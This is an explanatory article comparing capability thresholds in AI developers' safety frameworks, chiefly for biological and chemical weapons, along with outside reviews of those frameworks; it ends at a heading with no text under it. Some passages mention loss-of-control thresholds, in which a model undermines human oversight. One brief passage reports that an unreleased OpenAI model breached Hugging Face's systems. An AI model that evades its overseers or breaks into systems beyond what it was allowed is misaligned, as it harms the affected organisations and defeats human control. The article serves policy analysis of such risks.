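# Do AI developers' capability thresholds agree? Biological, cyber and autonomy thresholds compared across safety frameworks

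## What is a capability threshold, and how did developers come to publish them?

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out how they test models for severe risks and respond to the risks they find. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most of these frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop work on the model. The most common thresholds cover help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Some developers add loss of control, in which a model acts against the people meant to oversee it. Each company writes its own thresholds, so two equally dangerous models could have very different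 safeguards.

### The if-then rule

A capability threshold is a conditional promise. The developer tests a model for a dangerous ability and, if the model has it, applies safeguards chosen in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the company's original 2023 policy as a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Thresholds appeal partly because people who disagree about how soon a dangerous ability will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does. The company also makes its promise before it has a finished product at stake.

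OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical one creates a new route with no ready precedent. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reproduces these definitions in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with High capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with Critical capability needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

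OpenAI had to act on the Critical rule in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to ready models for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave the company's determination, the recorded decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold. It found that, with the right tools and access, Astra could discover unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and Astra became the first model that OpenAI designated Critical. The company was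 also under pressure that summer because another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Developers fix less of the "then" in advance than the phrase "if-then" suggests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company choose specific mitigations when a model reaches a capability level, based on the threats at that time. In August, with models approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework that contains them.

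Developers also test only at intervals, so a model can gain an ability between two tests. Google DeepMind, which calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), therefore sets an "alert threshold" below each one, meant to give warning if a model might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. In April 2026 it also added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) to catch less extreme risks sooner, according to a later update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). An alert threshold only triggers a closer look, whereas a TCL is a separate threshold with its own risk assessment, set where the likely harm would be "significant" but short of "severe".

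### Risk thresholds and compute thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm, or on its likelihood, beyond which the risk is unacceptable. To see how it differs from a capability threshold, suppose that N groups attempt an attack each year, that each succeeds with probability p₀ using its existing tools and p₁ with the model's help, and that each successful attack does harm H. The model then adds expected harm of N × (p₁ − p₀) × H a year. A risk threshold would cap that product. A capability threshold concerns mainly the difference p₁ − p₀, called uplift, for harms of a stated size. Developers can try to measure uplift in a laboratory before release, but they cannot measure N there. Safeguards can also lower the real p₁ without changing what the underlying model can do.

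Google DeepMind's procedure uses both. A model below every CCL and TCL poses an acceptable risk by definition, because it should lack the abilities that the harmful scenarios require. The company can still release a model that has reached a misuse level if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It may consider how well the mitigations work, how wide the release is, and whether other public models are as capable and less protected. The last of these concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available. The acceptance rule sets no numerical limit, and Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. The capability threshold is therefore a fairly definite trigger for considering risk, but the company still has to judge whether that risk is acceptable.

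Terminology differs between companies. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff assign each model a "risk threshold" of moderate, high or critical. This is in effect a capability threshold, because staff typically assign it by testing a version of the model without safeguards to judge how far it would contribute to a particular threat scenario. Meta handles the risk that remains after safeguards in a separate step.

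Training-compute thresholds are cruder. They count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. Developers know this figure before testing, so it is a convenient way to decide which models to scrutinize. At Meta, for example, a substantial increase in the computing resources behind an updated model is one trigger for a new public safety report, and crossing a threshold is another. But compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

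### Six elements to compare

Most thresholds are a sentence or two long, and two that look alike can differ in one important phrase. Six elements are worth checking in each: the actor the model helps, the task, the severity of the harm, the reference baseline (the tools the actor would have without the model), the proof required, and the consequence. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a good example because Anthropic specifies most of these elements.

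The actor is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programmes. Its task is to take a weapon from design to release, which would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists (Anthropic suggests hundreds). A model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for that specialist and the weapon could have consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic explains the baseline in a footnote to the word "otherwise", giving the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

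Anthropic commits to very little about what evidence would show that a model has crossed a threshold. It writes that it cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will decide this, and it relies on argument and analysis instead. It also admits that developers may differ widely over what good risk assessment is. Google DeepMind includes a standard of proof in its TCL for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches once the company "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control, so doubt is enough to place a model at that level. Anthropic's weapons threshold depends on what the model can do, so doubt puts a model over it only if the company chooses to err on the safe side, which is called a precautionary determination.

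At this threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for its graded sets of safeguards. ASL-3 includes filters on dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass those filters, and security measures. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the industry as a whole, which is to make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause this kind of catastrophe. It expects that this would require security at about the fourth of five levels that RAND, a research institute, has defined for protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard on its own.

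Splitting thresholds into parts like this helps prevent comparisons between ones that don't match. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns novices who want to make known biological or chemical threats, so its counterpart at Anthropic is the threshold for non-novel weapons, which concerns actors with a basic technical background. The two describe similar actors and tasks, but OpenAI specifies a baseline of the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's wording for non-novel weapons names no baseline.

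The scheme fits less well when no outside attacker is involved. In thresholds for AI that accelerates AI research, the actor is the developer, and its own rate of progress is part of the evidence that the threshold has been met. Google DeepMind's lower research threshold applies when a model "has been used" to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates, so a model can meet it only after the speed-up has happened.

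### From one proposal to twenty signatures

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to adopt one, on 19 September of that year. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind (2024) published its first framework on 17 May 2024, with critical capability levels (CCLs) for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic wrote that it had wanted to offer an example others could draw on when writing their own.

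Days after Google DeepMind published its framework, governments asked AI developers more generally to do what three companies had already done. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks under the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the results, lists the twenty companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, the chip designer Nvidia, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu AI, and South Korea's Naver and Samsung.

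The commitments ask every signatory to set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, would be "deemed intolerable", and to explain how it chose them and what it will do if a model reaches one. Each signatory also agrees not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

The word "intolerable" strictly describes a risk threshold, but the Seoul text lets companies define their thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors. Most of those that published thresholds chose capabilities. Companies also decide how much harm is too much, what baseline to measure against and which tests to run. A signatory should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate, and its thresholds should be consistent with international agreements that its government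 has joined. They don't have to be consistent with another company's thresholds, so a company could keep the Seoul promise in full with a threshold that no other signatory shares. Later laws in the EU and California also start from thresholds that the developer writes.

### The versions now in force

Developers revise these documents often, so a quoted threshold means little without its date. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists the four versions Google DeepMind has published, with their dates. Meta announced its second version, with a new title, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

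| Developer | Framework | Date of latest known version | Last sign that it is current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | December 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | September 2026, with a rewrite under way |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | 8 April 2026 | April 2026 |
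| xAI | Risk Management Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 | December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 | December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 | December 2025 |

The last three rows are the most likely to be out of date, because xAI, Amazon and Microsoft may each have revised their frameworks during 2026. OpenAI's row is the most likely to change next, although OpenAI had not published a finished rewrite by late November. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, which has the same title as Microsoft's, but that document explains how the company meets new legal requirements. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

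Anthropic has revised its framework fastest, publishing five versions between February and July 2026. Two of them rewrote thresholds, version 3.3 for novel weapons and version 3.4 for automated research. METR's December 2025 comparison used version 2.2, in which Anthropic's highest weapons threshold concerned help to "moderately resourced state programs". By July 2026, it concerned help to a well-funded team, which need not belong to any state.

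## Which developers have thresholds, and what have outside comparisons found?

By December 2025, nine developers had published capability thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Magic (a US start-up that builds coding models) and G42 (an Abu Dhabi technology group). Outside reviewers who list the parts of each framework find that most have the same parts. Those who grade the frameworks against the standards of aviation or nuclear power find that nearly all do badly, partly because their thresholds are vague. Neither method can show whether two developers' thresholds are set at the same level of danger.

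### Counting the parts

METR's *Common Elements* compares the texts of the safety frameworks. The first edition, in August 2024, covered three policies, and the latest, published on 9 December 2025, covers twelve. METR records which of nine elements each policy contains and reproduces the relevant passages.

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve included deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a process for updates. The least common element, included in only seven, was a stated intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. A developer that doesn't do this may conclude that a model is below a threshold it has crossed.

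These counts do not all cover the same developers. Magic has thresholds but no condition for halting deployment. South Korea's Naver has a condition for halting deployment without any thresholds, and Nvidia would halt development in some circumstances, though METR finds no capability threshold in its policy. Only six developers have thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42.

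METR also lists the threats each policy covers. Of the twelve policies, eleven address biological or chemical weapons in some form, eleven address some kind of cyber threat, and only six cover AI that automates AI research. Developers therefore agree much less on whether to cover AI research than on whether to cover weapons.

A count like this is more informative about the elements a policy lacks than about those it includes. If a company has no condition for halting development, nobody can later accuse it of breaking one. Magic calls its capability levels "illustrative" and promises to develop detailed tests later, yet they count the same as OpenAI's High and Critical levels, which have already led OpenAI to restrict a model. METR itself cautions that each policy takes a distinct approach.

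### Grading the content

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, assessed how much the same twelve developers commit to in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each score ranges from 0%, if the framework does not mention the practice, to 100%, if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

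Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The researchers also calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so most developers could improve their scores a great deal by borrowing from their peers.

Developers would gain less from borrowing each other's provisions on thresholds. Thresholds belong to the analysis and evaluation group, where the best provisions combined score only 39%, the lowest of the four groups. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored highest on thresholds expressed in words, with 50% each. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less on thresholds expressed in numbers. A typical threshold refers to "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. No developer scored above 10% for numerical targets for its safeguards against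 misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

No developer stated how likely a catastrophe would have to be before the risk became unacceptable. A few quantified severity, but their figures differ widely. xAI is concerned with events that could cause more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's figure for economic damage is more than a hundred times higher. These figures describe the harms each framework is meant to prevent, and a model's abilities could trigger safeguards at either company well before anyone could estimate the damage.

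*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk-management standards such as ISO 31000, under which an organization judges a risk by its likelihood and its consequences. In aviation, for example, catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The AI frameworks mostly describe a scenario to avoid without giving its likelihood, so it is unclear whether two tiers with the same name, even within one company, represent the same amount of risk.

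The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review by an international group of experts, similarly concluded in its November update that many frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to their effects in the world, so their risk thresholds are "often implicit". Outsiders have to use a company's actions, such as restricting access or delaying a release, to infer how much risk it accepts.

Aviation may be an unfair standard, because its regulators set limits using decades of accident records, and nobody has such records for AI-assisted attacks. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They suggest that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet, whereas good governance practices do exist and developers have not adopted them. A low score on thresholds is therefore weak evidence that a company is careless, but much better evidence that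 an outsider could not predict what it would do with a borderline model.

Later frameworks have not changed this verdict. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The evidence included the April 2026 frameworks from Google DeepMind and Meta and version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, yet the index still describes thresholds as "rarely quantitative". Reviewers for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had complained in December that companies lacked measurable thresholds.

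These critics are not fully independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, although the institute's own panel decided the grades. The memo by Ziosi and colleagues has three SaferAI staff among its authors. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, a role it discloses in the study that ranked the framework third. The critics' agreement therefore partly reflects a shared idea of what a good framework looks like.

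### Why one comparison finds convergence and another finds failure

Developers appear to be settling on a common model, judging by METR's counts, but to have barely started, judging by SaferAI's scores. The two findings are compatible. The table lists three of METR's elements alongside the overall scores from Stelling and colleagues.

| Developer | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Overall score |
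|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
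| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

The six developers with all three elements also have the six highest scores, although Amazon ties with Microsoft. The two methods give broadly similar results about which developers have fuller frameworks, but METR credits a developer for having any threshold, while SaferAI gives full marks only for one that is precise, justified and tied to a level of risk.

Roughly, METR looks at the structure of safety frameworks and SaferAI at their substance. But Stelling and colleagues warn that SaferAI's scores measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company could therefore score well with clearly defined thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model.

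The scores also measure how close each framework comes to an ideal, not how similar the frameworks are to one another. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all scored 21% on analysis and evaluation, though their thresholds look completely different. Two companies with identical thresholds could also get different scores if only one explained its reasoning. Only a comparison of the wording can show whether thresholds agree, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that earlier work had compared only structure.

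### The developers that differ most

xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmarks far more than most developers do, as METR (2025) noted in its March edition and repeated in December. A benchmark score has an obvious attraction, since anyone who runs the test can check whether the model has passed the line. But someone still has to show that the line corresponds to a danger in the world, and neither company scored well with SaferAI.

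Developers can also easily remove a numeric threshold. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds, and the final framework in August left them out. Without a published explanation, they point out, outsiders cannot tell whether such a change is a sensible correction or a weakened commitment. The August framework was still xAI's latest in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's panel found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment, and one reviewer called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

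Nvidia and Cohere also depart from the usual model by organizing their frameworks around risks in particular domains and uses, not just catastrophes. Cohere's concerns include malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. The company leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and AI systems that replicate themselves because it considers research on them too immature. Nvidia covers persuasion and large-scale discrimination as well as cyberattacks and weapons.

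Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks come closest to the ordinary risk-management practice that Ziosi and colleagues found missing elsewhere. Nvidia scores each risk by multiplying its likelihood, severity and observability. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of each harm from low to very high, and SaferAI gave it the best mark of any developer for setting priorities among risks. But neither framework describes a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become due, so their capability thresholds can't be compared with those of other developers.

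### Developers with no framework

METR's list, last updated in December 2025, counts published frameworks from twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Of the other two, IBM had published only a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. Of the four companies that MLex (2025) named as joining after the summit, Nvidia and Magic had published frameworks, while MiniMax and 01.AI had not.

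Mistral and Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, still had no thresholds on 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Nor did DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, neither of which signed the Seoul commitments. The gap is more serious because all four release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them, and users can remove safeguards built into the model. Applying a threshold before release is therefore the developer's last chance to keep a dangerous ability out of general use.

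DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have signed a different set of commitments, drawn up by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Signatories agree to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines" and to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields, but signing does not commit them to any particular threshold. The institute's panel gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F for safety frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. That grade is one step below the one given to xAI, which has published a framework.

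Staff from some of these companies, including Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, nonetheless contributed to a report that recommends setting capability thresholds in advance for risks whose consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. The World Internet Conference published the report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), in November. It does not represent the views of the contributors' employers.

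## Do the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons agree?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have broadly similar lower thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. All three worry that a model could help people with little training or money carry out an attack they could not manage alone. They measure that help differently, though, so a model could cross one company's threshold and stay below another's. They agree much less about more advanced abilities. Google DeepMind has no higher threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI each have one, but the two describe different abilities and have very different consequences.

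### Help for people with limited means

The table compares the lower thresholds. Google DeepMind's applies to CBRN weapons, meaning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

| | Anthropic: non-novel weapons | OpenAI: High | Google DeepMind: CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Actor | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
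| Task | Create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Unspecified "reference scenarios" |
| Degree of help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables the task | "Uplift" |
| Harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | No scale in the threshold itself | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Baseline | None named | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |

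Anthropic and OpenAI define the actor by skill. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, who could be a software engineer who has never worked in a laboratory. OpenAI requires the background to be relevant, so the same engineer might not count. If so, OpenAI's novice starts with a little more knowledge, and a slightly weaker model could help that person achieve the same result.

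Google DeepMind defines the actor by resources instead. A trained biologist working alone on a small budget has few resources but is not a novice, so a model that helped only that biologist could cross Google DeepMind's threshold without crossing the other two. A model that helped only a wealthy amateur could cross the other two but not Google DeepMind's.

Anthropic's threshold also involves a longer task, because its novice must deploy the threat as well as create it, while OpenAI's only has to create it. A model that helped with creation but not deployment would cross OpenAI's threshold but, on a strict reading, not Anthropic's.

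OpenAI's wording is more demanding on this point, although "significantly" may sound stronger than "meaningful". OpenAI's threshold requires assistance that "enables" novices to succeed, whereas a model can significantly help someone who still fails. OpenAI doesn't specify how many novices must succeed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the current version, points out that the wording could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. A model would cross the threshold much sooner under the first reading than under the second.

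OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's May 2026 document on its legal obligations, helps clarify what "meaningful" means. It repeats the High wording as the second of three tiers and adds examples. A first-tier model offers little more than a search engine, or gives general information that an expert would have to interpret. Help from a second-tier model resembles a conversation with a subject expert, and a non-specialist can use it to solve problems as they arise. OpenAI's threshold therefore depends largely on whether the user still needs an expert.

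The same legal document shows that the wording of a threshold is a poor guide to the size of the harm. OpenAI uses the same description of a dangerous model there and in its Preparedness Framework, but the minimum harm is dozens of times higher in the framework. The framework covers harm to thousands of people, while the risks in the legal document include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

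Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and declines to adopt any legal definition. Its examples of catastrophic risk are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", both far worse than a few thousand deaths. If Anthropic means the same thing by "catastrophic damages" in its weapons threshold, it means a much worse attack than OpenAI does. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe".

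### An ability or an outcome

OpenAI's biological threshold depends on what a model enables someone to do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm is likely to follow. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* draws the same distinction between the two companies' cyber thresholds, and concludes that a model could meet OpenAI's High cyber threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that 100 groups attempt an attack each year, that a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The expected number of additional deaths each year is:

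100 × (0.001 − 0.0001) × 10,000 = 900

Anthropic could reasonably call a tenfold improvement significant help. OpenAI could reasonably say that a model has not enabled novices to do something if 999 in 1,000 still fail at it. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether 900 expected deaths is harm "at severe scale". It could also take the phrase to mean the harm from the attack itself, in which case the relevant figure is 10,000 deaths.

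If only one group attempted an attack each year, the expected number of additional deaths would fall to nine, even though the model is the same. Anthropic and OpenAI would have no reason to change their answers, but Google DeepMind might. Its approach tracks the danger to the public more closely, but it depends on the number of attempts, which tests of the model cannot measure.

Google DeepMind is also the only one of the three with a separate threshold for lesser harm. This threshold, a Tracked Capability Level for CBRN weapons, covers the same actors as the main one. The company may therefore act on a model earlier than its main threshold suggests, but how much earlier is unclear because it does not quantify the "significant" harm that the lower threshold covers.

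The safeguards at this lower level are more alike than the wording of the thresholds. All three companies restrict misuse of the released model and protect its weights from theft. OpenAI requires its High standard of protection against misuse before external release, and Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on ASL-3. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also recommends security somewhat above RAND's second level, with additional measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

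### More advanced abilities

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class defined by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Or, once connected to suitable equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat "without human intervention".

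Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons applies to a model that can replace a leading specialist on a well-resourced team. Both companies have disasters of a similar size in mind, since OpenAI refers to threats that could kill millions of people and Anthropic to events at least as bad as COVID-19.

The abilities themselves match less well. OpenAI's threshold requires a model that enables an expert to create a new threat, while Anthropic's requires one that gives a team a particular kind of expertise it lacks. A model that helped a leading specialist do more, but was of little use without one, could be Critical at OpenAI and remain below Anthropic's threshold. The reverse seems less likely. OpenAI would probably count the recent PhDs on Anthropic's team as experts, so a model that replaced their missing specialist would probably also be Critical.

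OpenAI's threshold also covers some threats that are not new. Its automation test applies to a "regulated or novel" biological threat, so a model that could produce a known agent without human help would be Critical. Anthropic would consider that model under its lower threshold. Anthropic's upper threshold is wider in that it explicitly includes chemical weapons. OpenAI's automation test covers only biological threats, and its example of a novel threat is also biological.

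Taken literally, OpenAI's upper threshold is probably easier to reach than Anthropic's, and it also requires a stricter response. At Critical, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. At the comparable level, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to an attack, and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them, but it doesn't promise to halt development.

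Anthropic's position used to be closer to OpenAI's because it promised to pause in its original policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay only in particular competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead.

Google DeepMind has no equivalent to either upper threshold. Version 3.1 of its framework defines "CBRN uplift level 1" but no second level. A model able to replace a world-leading specialist would almost certainly have passed level 1 already, so Google DeepMind would have safeguards in place, but the framework would not require stronger ones at that point.

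The gap matters most for the security of model weights. Google DeepMind justifies its recommended security level by arguing that the people who would gain most from a level 1 model probably couldn't carry out a sophisticated theft. That reasoning is much weaker for a model that could help a well-funded team. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect such a model at roughly RAND's fourth security level, two levels above the one on which Google DeepMind bases its recommendation.

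OpenAI's side of the comparison may change once it finishes rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

### How Anthropic rewrote its upper threshold

Anthropic already had a threshold for models that could help people with basic training. It added the upper threshold in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, to clarify which abilities would require more than ASL-3. The upper threshold originally covered all CBRN weapons and applied to models that could "substantially uplift" the work of state programmes with moderate resources.

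On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0. The upper threshold no longer required a state programme. It now covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to make and use novel chemical or biological weapons.

In April, Anthropic conceded in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the safety report published with the model, that many models already met this threshold if it was read literally. The problem is the word "help". A model that saves a team of experts weeks of reading and analysis has helped them significantly, even if they would have reached the same result without it. Almost any good research assistant could do that, so the threshold could not distinguish the models that worried Anthropic from ordinary capable ones.

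Versions 3.1 and 3.2, both published in April, did not change the wording. In version 3.3, on 26 May, Anthropic replaced it with the current test of whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In a brief explanation, the company said that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". Version 3.4 kept the new test.

The new test is narrower because it covers only scarce expertise, which Anthropic assumes is "currently the primary barrier" to developing novel weapons. A model is considered dangerous if it removes that barrier, and saving time on the rest of the project no longer counts. If equipment or materials turned out to be the main barrier, a model could meet the test without making an attack much more likely, or fall short of it while removing an obstacle that mattered more.

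Anthropic had a good reason to replace a threshold that many models met, because a threshold that is always met is not a useful warning. But it also made the threshold harder to reach just after admitting that models had reached it, and a company that found its own rules inconvenient would have done the same. Anthropic's public admission counts in its favour, but a worked example of a model that met the old wording and not the new one would have been better evidence, because outsiders could then have judged whether that model was harmless.

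Overall, the revision moved Anthropic's threshold further from OpenAI's Critical threshold. The old test was whether a model could significantly help expert-backed teams. This was similar in form to OpenAI's test of enabling an expert, but required less of the model. Under the new test, the model must supply the expertise itself. That is slightly closer to OpenAI's automation test, since both concern a model doing work that now needs a skilled person, but in Anthropic's test the model works with a human team, while in OpenAI's it works alone.

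### Radiological and nuclear weapons

Of the three frameworks, only Google DeepMind's includes radiological and nuclear weapons in its main threshold. However, the same short sentence covers all four kinds of weapon, and the framework does not describe the scenarios behind it, so a reader cannot tell what a model would have to do to count as a nuclear risk.

OpenAI has not set High or Critical thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons. It places them in a research category, which it uses for risks that it cannot yet measure well enough or that fail its other tests for a full threshold. If a model could meaningfully help someone create a radiological threat, or help with a nuclear one while remaining undetected, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

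OpenAI explains in the legal document that much of the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, so the company cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It adds that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialized equipment, which a model cannot provide. These are good reasons for starting with biology, but they apply less well to radiological weapons, which OpenAI puts in the same category without giving a separate argument.

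Anthropic's 2025 thresholds covered CBRN weapons, but both of its current ones cover only chemical and biological weapons.

### Four other developers

Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft define their thresholds in still other ways. The table paraphrases their 2025 frameworks. Meta replaced its framework in April 2026, so its row describes the earlier version.

| Developer | Date | Whom the model helps | What puts a model over the line |
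|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | February 2025 | Less skilled actors seeking known weapons, or highly skilled actors seeking high-impact biological ones | Significant uplift towards a threat scenario (high), or uniquely enabling it (critical) |
| xAI | August 2025 | Any user | The model answers 1 in 20 or more of the questions it is meant to refuse |
| Amazon | February 2025 | People who are not subject experts | Expert-level instruction that lets them reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon |
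| Microsoft | February 2025 | Anyone seeking a CBRN weapon | Significant uplift in developing and deploying one |

Amazon's wording is the closest to OpenAI's High, since both require a non-expert to succeed. Amazon's is more demanding because the non-expert must be able to deploy the weapon as well as make it, and to do so reliably. A model that led to occasional success might not qualify. Microsoft doesn't limit the actor's skill, so its wording could cover a model that helped only experts, which is the problem Anthropic ran into with its upper threshold.

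xAI's figure is the easiest to check, but it measures something else. A model with a great deal of dangerous knowledge passes if it refuses almost every dangerous question, and a harmless model fails if it answers too many. The limit therefore applies to xAI's safeguards, while the other developers' thresholds mostly concern what a model could do without them.

### What counts as evidence

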